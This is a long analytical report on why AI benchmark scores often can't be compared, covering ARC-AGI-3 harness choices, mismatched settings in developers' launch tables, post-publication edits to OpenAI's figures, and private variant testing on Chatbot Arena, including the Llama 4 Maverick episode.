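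Like other common harnesses, the Standard harness can favour some models. It keeps visible replies and discards private reasoning, which helps models that explain themselves in their replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an unresolved complaint that the foundation tested Sol through an older type of interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. If the complaint is correct, Sol was at a disadvantage compared with Opus 5.

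Calling a harness "minimal" also obscures many design choices. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists some that the benchmark leaves open. A harness can show the model a picture, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or only what changed since the last move. It can ask for one action or several and let the model run code. The foundation chose text grids, one action at a time and no code. These choices are reasonable, but so are others. The 175,000-character limit is hard to defend as neutral in a test of learning over hundreds of moves.

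Harnesses that give a model more help raise scores further. The harness in *Schema* lets a model write a program that simulates the game, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the simulation. Sol completed all 183 levels of the public games with this harness, after scoring 13.3 percent on the same games with the official harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's. No single result therefore represents the model's true ability.

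According to The Decoder, François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use. The evidence supports this distinction. The harness built around a few public games worked very well on one game and not at all on another, while Astra with the adapter averaged close to a perfect score on 55 games that OpenAI had no access to when it designed the settings.

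But Chollet's rule doesn't make scores comparable, because a general-purpose feature can help one developer's model more than another's, and some developers may not offer it. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" but considered it acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time. The foundation's technical report predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would become part of the developers' own services, as step-by-step reasoning already had. This has now happened with compaction, so a test that excludes it measures what the model can do without part of the service that customers buy.

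The foundation published both results because they measure different things. The Standard score shows how models compare through one simple interface. The adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Customers who care more about the adapter score should compare it only with other models' adapter scores.

### The results list in November

The foundation's policy promises to report the two results separately and label the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that its results may come from either one. But the rows in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026, show one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without a label. Other evidence identifies the harness for some of them:

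| Model | Listed score (%) | Harness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | Standard | OpenAI's July post |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | Standard | Tested in July, before the foundation introduced the adapter |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95 | Provider Adapter | Matches the adapter result, not 62.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00 | Provider Adapter | Press report |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.00 | Not stated | |
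| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44 | Not stated | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37 | Not stated | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46 | Not stated | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 | Not stated | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 | Not stated | |

Faisal (2026) wrote the press report on GPT-6.2 Astra in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two Grok models the foundation listed in July and August also predate the adapter, so their scores of 0.32 and 2.11 percent should be Standard results.

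The missing labels matter most near the top of the list. If Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 percent in the Standard harness, it did far better than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 percent there. If it used an adapter, it did slightly worse than Astra, and the list doesn't show which it used. Even if all six models above 96 percent used adapters, their order would mean little, because Astra's adapter scores varied by about 3 points across effort levels.

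The list doesn't make clear whether adapters changed the ranking or only raised every score. The clearest evidence covers two OpenAI models. With adapters, Sol gained 25 points on the public games and Astra gained 37 on the semi-private ones. Astra would almost certainly beat Sol with or without an adapter.

The question remains open for comparisons between developers. Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the semi-private games without them, so The Decoder was comparing results from different games and settings when it wrote that Sol beat Opus 5. Sol's estimated 22 percent on the semi-private games would still leave it behind Opus 5, which might also improve with its own adapter. Answering the question would require both scores for several developers' models on the same games. Those models would also need to score well below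 100 percent, because the scores can't show differences between leading models if an adapter raises them all to 100 percent.

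## What developers' launch tables show

OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 row compared Astra in one harness with rivals in another. Developers have published this kind of comparison since at least 2023. They usually describe some of their settings in footnotes, model cards or separate methodology documents, so a patient reader can often work out how comparable the numbers in a row are.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

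When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported a score of 90.0 percent on MMLU and said that no earlier model had outperformed human experts on the test. Its launch table put this score beside 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 had answered each question once, after a prompt with five worked examples, while Gemini Ultra had answered each question 32 times with step-by-step reasoning. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, Google scored the majority answer. Otherwise, Google scored the answer the model gave when always picking the most likely token. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model using questions separate from those it scored.

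Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), includes both models' scores under four methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, one answer | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Majority vote over 32 answers | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Google's new method with 32 answers | 90.0 | 87.3 |

Gemini Ultra led only under Google's new method. The launch table showed a 3.6-point lead, but the lead was 2.7 points when both models used that method, and Gemini Ultra trailed by 2.7 points when both used five worked examples, the usual version of the test. This wasn't gaming, because Google labelled each score in the table with its method and published the other results. But anyone who remembered only the two headline numbers would have had the wrong ranking for the usual version.

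xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced accusations of publishing misleading charts for its model Grok 3 in February 2025, as *Behind the Numbers* (2025) recalls. The dispute was about AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The bars for the Grok 3 models had a lighter section on top, which showed the result of a majority vote over 64 answers. The bar for OpenAI's o3-mini had no such section. Grok 3 reached 93.3 percent with the vote, which put it above o3-mini at high effort, but it scored lower than o3-mini on single attempts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. It had, when it announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, but those charts compared OpenAI's own models with one another and showed the vote for all of them.

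### Settings that change between releases

The o1 announcement gave three scores for the same model on the 2024 AIME: 74 percent with one answer per problem, 83 percent with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93 percent when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. For o3, OpenAI took a vote over 8 answers instead of 64. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped the vote and given the model tools, and it warned readers not to directly compare scores with and without tools. Changes in OpenAI's published AIME scores over time therefore reflect changes in method as well as progress.

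The same thing happened on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug-fixing problems:

| Release | Problems | Tools and reasoning | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool | Not stated |
| Claude 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off | 5 for Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort | 5 |
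| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 | Not stated | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submit tool | 10 |

These differences don't all matter equally. Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 doesn't raise the expected score, but turning reasoning on can change which problems the model can solve. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent without reasoning and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent with it, so the two scores can't show whether the underlying model improved. Anthropic used 80.8 percent as the headline score for Opus 4.6 and reported in a footnote that a modified prompt had raised it to 81.4 percent.

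Readers can calculate how much a missing subset could change a score. OpenAI continued to use 477 problems after o3-mini, and in August 2025 it reported 74.9 percent for GPT-5. Anthropic had just reported 74.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full set would have been 71.5 percent, and if it had solved them all, 76.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's score is between these two figures, so readers can't tell from the published scores which model was ahead. Anthropic had faced the same difficulty with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because 11 problems didn't work on its computers. It counted them as failures in its main result, which lowered the score from 63.7 to 62.3 percent.

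Changes like these can have ordinary causes. If a team plans ten runs and three fail during launch week, it may average five of the successful ones rather than delay the release.

### Unequal reasoning effort

Developers sometimes give competitors' models the better setting. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) compares Grok 4.6 with competitors on more than 20 benchmarks, and in most of the charts Grok ran at "high" effort while the leading Claude and GPT models ran at "max". Grok 4.6 also had a higher setting, "xhigh", and the card reports scores at both settings for four benchmarks. Grok scored higher at xhigh on all four, by 0.6 points on a computer-aided design test, 0.9 and 1.1 on two coding tests, and 7.0 on EEBench, an electrical engineering test. Its EEBench score rose from 53.0 percent, just below Claude Fable 5's 54.2, to 60.0 percent.

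xAI therefore probably understated its model in some of the other charts. On APEX-Agents, which simulates professional office work, Grok 4.6 at high effort trailed Fable 5 at maximum effort by only 1.7 points. Outside firms ran most of the public benchmarks, and the card doesn't explain who chose the effort levels or why. It also took the best available result for each rival on the coding benchmark DeepSWE.

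One chart departs from this pattern. On DeepSearchQA, which tests multi-step web research, xAI listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort with 75.0 percent, behind Grok 4.6 with 81.6 percent. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports 93.1 percent for Sol at maximum effort on a benchmark of the same name. Effort may not explain all of the gap between Sol's two scores, since xAI used its own implementation of the test. xAI's chart is not wholly favorable to Grok 4.6, which trails its predecessor, Grok 4.5.

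Reporting Grok 4.6 at a lower effort setting made its successor's improvement look larger. xAI trained Grok 4.7 with Cursor, and the launch table in Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介* ("Introducing Grok 4.7") compares the new model at xhigh effort with Grok 4.6 at high. Their EEBench scores are 64.0 and 53.0 percent, an apparent gain of 11 points. Grok 4.6 had already scored 60.0 percent at xhigh, so the gain at equal effort is 4 points. The table labels the effort levels, but readers would need the older model card to know how much they affect the scores. On DeepSWE, the same table compares the two models fairly, with both at high effort.

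Some tables leave out the effort level for one column. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, examined Anthropic's September launch page for Claude Opus 5.5, which states that testing used maximum effort but doesn't give the setting for the older Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7. Maier argues that either the new model improved enormously or the old one ran under conditions that didn't suit it. OpenAI had listed Opus 5 at 30.0 percent on the same benchmark about three weeks earlier, so Anthropic appears not to have lowered the old score for its launch, though the effort level is still unknown.

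### Four launches in one week

Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made major model announcements in the first week of September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Three of the companies reported their new model's score on version 1.1 of DeepSWE within two days of Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.1. The scores were 75.4 percent for Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1 for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4 for Fable 5.1. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) points out that these scores don't come from one controlled experiment, although they look like four places on one leaderboard.

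Developers took most of their rivals' scores from other sources. Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from the leaderboard of Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards, though Anthropic ran some tests itself. OpenAI's footnotes give no source for its DeepSWE row. Marie infers that OpenAI copied numbers too, because the score it lists for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's exactly and other rows repeat whole groups of figures from Anthropic's table.

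Copying introduced small discrepancies. The table compares DeepSWE scores, in percent, with Google's figures as Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, reproduced them:

| Model | Google's table | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7 | Not listed | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | 73.0 | 72.7 |

Opus 5 beats Gemini in Google's table but loses to it in OpenAI's, probably because of rounding and updates to the leaderboard. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Datacurve's leaderboard on 4 September showed 74 percent for both Opus 5 and Gemini and 73 percent for Sol. Meta seems to have copied these whole numbers and added a zero after the decimal point.

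DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, too few to support either order. A 0.3-point difference is a third of a task. With one run per model, a score near 74 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, so scores between 72.7 and 75.4 percent are too close to rank the models. Even the 8-point gap between Muse Spark and Fable 5.1 is only nine tasks.

This row is otherwise more comparable than most, because Datacurve runs every model in mini-SWE-agent and Meta used the same harness. But Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 at a "max" setting that customers couldn't yet use, and published no margin of error. The model wasn't on the leaderboard when Tenten checked two days after the launch.

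A copied score can also end up under the wrong model's name. Cursor's later table lists Fable 5.1 at 70.0 percent on DeepSWE instead of 67.4. xAI's August model card had listed the older Fable 5 at 70.0, so someone may have copied that score, although a new run could also have produced it.

### One model, several scores

The discrepancies on AutomationBench are much larger. Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, designed this benchmark to test whether agents can carry out office workflows, such as updating customer records and sending the right messages. The three tables give these scores, in percent:

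| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 18.1 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 41.4 | Not listed |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Not listed | Not listed | 49.6 |

Chance can't explain a gap of more than 23 points for Opus 5, because runs usually vary by no more than 1 percent, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Meta may have used different tasks. Zapier ranks models on a private set of tasks and offers an easier public set of 600 for research. Meta may instead have used a different scoring rule. On Zapier's leaderboard, a model gets credit for a task only if the result meets every condition. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a variant whose headline score is the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any rules. Fable 5 scored 48.6 percent on this variant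 but 17.4 percent in OpenAI's table, a gap of 31 points, larger than the one for Opus 5. Meta's launch table gives only the name "AutomationBench", which fits either explanation.

Scores from different tables don't belong in one ranking, even though each table may be fair to the models within it. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 49.6 percent in Meta's table and Astra scored 41.4 in OpenAI's, but Astra is probably stronger at this kind of work. Opus 5 appears in both tables, which allows a rough comparison. Muse Spark scored slightly below Opus 5 in Meta's test, while Astra scored 14.5 points above it in OpenAI's.

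Opus 5 has at least four scores on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a desktop computer. Anthropic reported 75.4 percent in its table for Fable 5.1, and Google copied that figure. Meta listed 68.3 percent, and OpenAI listed 70.2 percent. Anthropic later reported 74.0 percent in its launch table for Opus 5.5. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, while OpenAI's table uses the official settings and a subset of tasks that need no internet access. The benchmark's creators ran the Claude models on that subset.

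The choice of Opus 5 score decided which model appeared to lead. Astra scored 72.6 percent, while Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent under the official settings and 75.4 percent on Anthropic's modified version of the test. OpenAI had a good reason to reject the modified-test score, but doing so also put Astra ahead. Google, by contrast, listed a score from Anthropic's modified version beside its own results, and the disclosure that would have warned readers was in another company's document.

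Developers have adopted rules for choosing which score to report when a rival model has several. In *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta promised to compare the first Muse Spark model against the better of each rival's self-reported score and Meta's own reproduction, with every model at its highest reasoning effort. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* uses rivals' self-reported scores at the highest available effort, and Google ran a few tests itself where no published score existed. Meta's rule protects rivals from a careless or hostile re-run, but it also slightly inflates their scores on average because it takes the better of two noisy results.

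Such rules don't equalise the work that goes into each test. FrontierCode grades whether code is good enough to merge into a real project. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction for this benchmark, telling it to avoid unnecessary tests and complexity and to follow the project's conventions. The benchmark grades exactly these qualities. OpenAI disclosed the full text, noted that it resembled the instruction in its product Codex, and said it hadn't optimised the text for the test. The footnote mentions only Astra, so other models probably didn't receive the instruction. Even with it, Astra scored 64.5 percent on the larger version of the benchmark, just behind Fable 5 at 64.9.

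### Figures that OpenAI edited after publication

OpenAI published its Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. It told Forlini that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Forlini compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed. The last column here comes from a later version of OpenAI's page:

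| Score (%) | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78, then 83 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
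| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Astra, coding | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |

The edits to the FrontierMath row favored Astra most. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Astra's score stayed at 97.6 percent, but OpenAI briefly lowered Fable 5.1's from 87.8 to 78 percent, which doubled Astra's lead from about 10 points to 20. Most of the scores in this row correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41, so the drop would be four problems. A second run could plausibly differ by that much, but that would not explain why OpenAI replaced the first result with the second and then went back.

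Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that benchmaxxing, the re-running of tests to maximise scores, is quick to do and good for marketing. They also criticised the technical documentation, which doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't calculate whether a change from 4.2 to 2.0 percent is within random variation. OpenAI called the edits fixes. Forlini reports that separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team, an arrangement that could plausibly lead to mistakes and late corrections.

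TNW judged that the edits ran mostly in OpenAI's favour. That was fair at the time but fits the later version of the page less well, because OpenAI had by then reversed the changes to the hallucination and FrontierMath scores. The remaining edits raised Astra's coding score by 0.2 points and, on the medical test HealthBench Professional, raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by 1.5 points and Claude Opus 5's by 1.9. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran the Claude models on that test itself, and Opus 5 answered when Fable 5.1's provider refused. The reversals may reflect honest confusion during a hurried launch, or OpenAI may have retreated after a journalist noticed the edits, since Forlini contacted the company while the figures were still changing.

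The ExploitBench edit put Astra at a disadvantage from the start because it doubled the older model's score on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher score reflected a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. In the later footnote, OpenAI emphasized instead that the 5.5 percent score was an artefact of a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face, and reported 11.5 percent for Sol with fewer limits. OpenAI kept the lower score in its table while acknowledging that it understates Sol's ability.

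Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI wasn't surprised by the edits, but he would like companies to explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. xAI does part of this in its Grok 4.6 card, which opens with a dated list of changes, including corrected results on four benchmarks. The list leaves out the old scores and the reasons for the changes. Readers of OpenAI's page could find out about its changes only through an internet archive.

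### Intent and unpublished runs

Published settings can show that a comparison was unequal and sometimes how much this affected the results. They are poor evidence of motive, because the same practices can also make the developer's own model look worse. xAI tested Grok 4.6 below its highest effort setting. Anthropic published a lower DeepSWE score for Fable 5.1 than the 69.9 percent OpenAI's table lists for that model's predecessor. OpenAI listed Astra at 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, beside 65.0 percent for Fable 5.1. Companies don't remove every unfavourable row, but outsiders can't tell how many they have removed.

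The embargoed draft of OpenAI's announcement reveals a choice between runs that readers rarely see. The draft gave Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort. The published page gave 99.9 percent, which matches the result at high effort. OpenAI's rule of reporting the best score at any effort level would produce this change. Because ARC Prize published all six results, readers can see that the rule added 1.3 points over the run at maximum effort. For most other rows in the table, they can see only the best score.

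Similar doubts apply to the Grok 4.6 card. It gives results at both high and xhigh effort for four benchmarks, only xhigh for PartBench (a test of mechanical design), and only high for most of the rest. The evaluators may have run just those settings, or they may have run both everywhere and published the second result only where it helped. The card would look the same either way, so readers would need the evaluators' records of every run to tell which happened.

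## Private testing on human-preference leaderboards

Outsiders have counted some of the unpublished runs developers made on Chatbot Arena, the website whose public votes Messing analysed. Researchers from several universities opened it in 2023. It later became LMArena, and a company now runs it as Arena. Visitors type any prompt they like, and two anonymous models answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal don't count, and developers can enter unreleased models under codenames.

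### From votes to a ranking

A simple count of wins would penalise a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model i a strength β_i, and the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

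Suppose model A wins three-quarters of its votes against B, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B wins two-thirds of its votes against C, which is odds of 2 to 1. Under the formula the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time, even if voters never compare the two directly. On the Elo scale, where odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points, A is 191 points above B and 311 above C. Most gaps near the top of a ranking are far smaller. A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57 percent of votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51 percent.

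### Counting the hidden variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, which the site calls battles, and ranking data on 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking. They began asking questions after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

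The Arena's public data left out private tests, so the team collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. The team found 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, just before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate ranking for models that handle images. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Developers didn't have to publish a variant's score, so they could test many variants and publish only the score they liked best.

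The counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker and a small sample can miss variants. Singh and colleagues also never saw the hidden variants' scores, so they could estimate how many attempts a developer made but not how much the results varied. The best-of-k calculation needs both numbers, and readers of most launch tables have neither.

### How much the extra attempts are worth

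Singh and colleagues estimated the gain in a simulation. They drew variants from a distribution centred on 1,200 points, simulated battles between models, and kept the highest-scoring variant. The paper's main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points from 10. By the best-of-k formula, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 27 points between variants, and the second implies 65. The estimated gain therefore depends mostly on how much variation the researchers assumed.

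In March 2025, Cohere also tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of its small model Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

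The Arena team disputed the estimates in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and offered a much lower one. The table converts the results to the gain over an average variant, which for two variants is half the gap between them:

| Evidence | Variants | Gain (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, main text | 20 | About 50 |
| Simulation, summary | 10 | About 100 |
| Live test, identical copies | 2 | 8.5 |
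| Live test, different versions | 2 | 19 |
| Arena team's calculation, after 3,000 votes | 50 | About 11 |

The Arena team is right that the simulation's variance was assumed rather than measured. The team's figure of 11 points is also plausible, since Messing projected 10 points for 27 variants at a similar number of votes. But both figures describe the effect of luck, which fades as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues' simulation also includes real differences between variants, which persist. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ignore these differences.

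LMArena welcomes score gains that come from real differences between variants, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence of private testing as a development tool, but a weaker defence of the ranking, because a developer who tests 27 variants can overtake a slightly better rival who tests one. The argument also depends on customers receiving the variant that won.

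A gain of even 11 points may move a model up a few places in a crowded part of the ranking, since four models fell within the 17 points between Cohere's identical copies.

### The rest of the Arena's reply

LMArena correctly pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal ability. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained from the noise. Reiter writes in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that reporting the score of the luckiest variant "is not meaningful".

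The team responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for. It had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, though some of the nine were part of Cohere's experiment. The team also said its policy was not secret, because rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised in the same reply that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the permission to test many at once had been easy to miss.

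Private tests also give developers data, because they see the prompts visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google's 19.2 percent. On some days, a single model from either company took part in as many as 34 percent of battles, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3 percent. The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

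LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8 percent when the true figure was 40.9 percent. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper's figure covers only fully open-source models, and the paper lists models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, separately at 29.7 percent. Together the two groups make up 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's number. LMArena said exposure is unequal because it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and the largest companies have many of those models. That is a reason for the imbalance, but those companies still get more data.

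To find out what such data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures:

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with an AI model as the judge. The win rate rose 112 percent in relative terms, while the score on the MMLU exam didn't improve. LMArena correctly objected that a fixed test with an AI judge isn't the Arena. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't measure the effect on human votes. Reiter, for example, misread the figure as showing that training on the data "can double Arena scores".

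### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In its announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put this version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many people assumed that the score belonged to the downloadable model, although Meta had called the tested version "experimental".

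Users soon noticed that the experimental and released versions behaved differently. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The Decoder cautions that score differences between models were often marginal, so the 30-place gap between the versions exaggerates the difference in quality.

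The Arena already had a way to correct for answer style. It adds to the Bradley-Terry calculation how much longer one answer is than the other, and how many more headings, bold passages and list items it has. The calculation then estimates how strongly each difference sways voters, and the corrected scores compare the models as if their answers had the same length and formatting. When the Arena introduced this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

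Correcting for length and formatting lowered the experimental Maverick only from second to fifth, so they don't seem to explain most of its advantage over the released model. Emoticons and a friendlier tone, which the correction doesn't cover, may have contributed. The correction also doesn't distinguish long answers that are padded from those that are more complete.

The Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta acknowledged using a chat version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and said users were reporting uneven quality because services were still adjusting their software. That might explain poor performance outside the Arena, but not why Meta had entered a different model in the ranking.

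Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter in a later interview with the Financial Times. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His testimony is important because he was a senior insider, but it may be second-hand, since The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

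Nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how the experimental version compared with the 27 private variants. Its high rank was probably not just luck, because visitors did prefer its answers. The problem was that Meta used one model's score to advertise another.

### The rules in late 2026

Arena tightened its policy after the incident. A developer who wants a score listed before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The public must get access to the model within two weeks of the score's publication. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the ranking until Arena can test the model again.

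Singh and colleagues had asked for broader reforms, and Arena has adopted only some of them:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant | Arena shares results privately, and developers may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such requirement |
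| Choose the pairings that most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for released models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena maintains a public list |

Developers can therefore still test many variants and reveal one. The main safeguard is a "preliminary" label, which Arena attaches to the score of any model that it tested anonymously before release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) dates the label to 18 September 2025. The label stays until the released model has collected enough new votes. These votes help correct a score that was high by luck, because they played no part in choosing the variant. The label doesn't show how many variants the developer tried, and the first headlines may appear while the score is still preliminary.

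In its reply to Singh and colleagues, the Arena team promised to label a score only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to wait for 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule sets no minimum number of models, so the label applies more widely than the team first planned, but the rule doesn't specify how many votes are "enough".

Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, which limits the effect of unequal exposure on scores, though not on access to data. Arena now also reports a range of possible ranks for each model, which makes close results easier to interpret. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. Cohere's two identical copies would have had overlapping ranges, so readers would have seen them as tied.

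Some free choices remain. Reasoning effort still varies between entries, although Arena puts it in the model's name. On 12 November 2026, Arena added GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort to its ranking of agents, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose a system prompt for a released model, but the current version no longer mentions this option.

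Arena also introduced AutoEvals in July 2026, which its *Product Changelog* (2026) describes as a ranking by reward models. These are programs that predict which answer people would prefer. Given Messing's results for single AI judges, private testing could distort such a ranking more than one based on human votes, because a developer could search for a variant that the reward models score highly.

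### The mix of prompts

A preference ranking also depends on what visitors ask. If one model is better at Russian and another at mathematics, their order depends on how many Russian and mathematical prompts visitors submit. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, the researchers found the language in which it ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language without altering any votes.

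Some models rose by as many as 15 places. An older Reka model moved from 33rd to 18th with extra Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B moved from 38th to 23rd with extra Croatian prompts. Adding as few as 500 battles could change a model's rank. Grouping the prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content instead of by language produced gains of up to 14 places.

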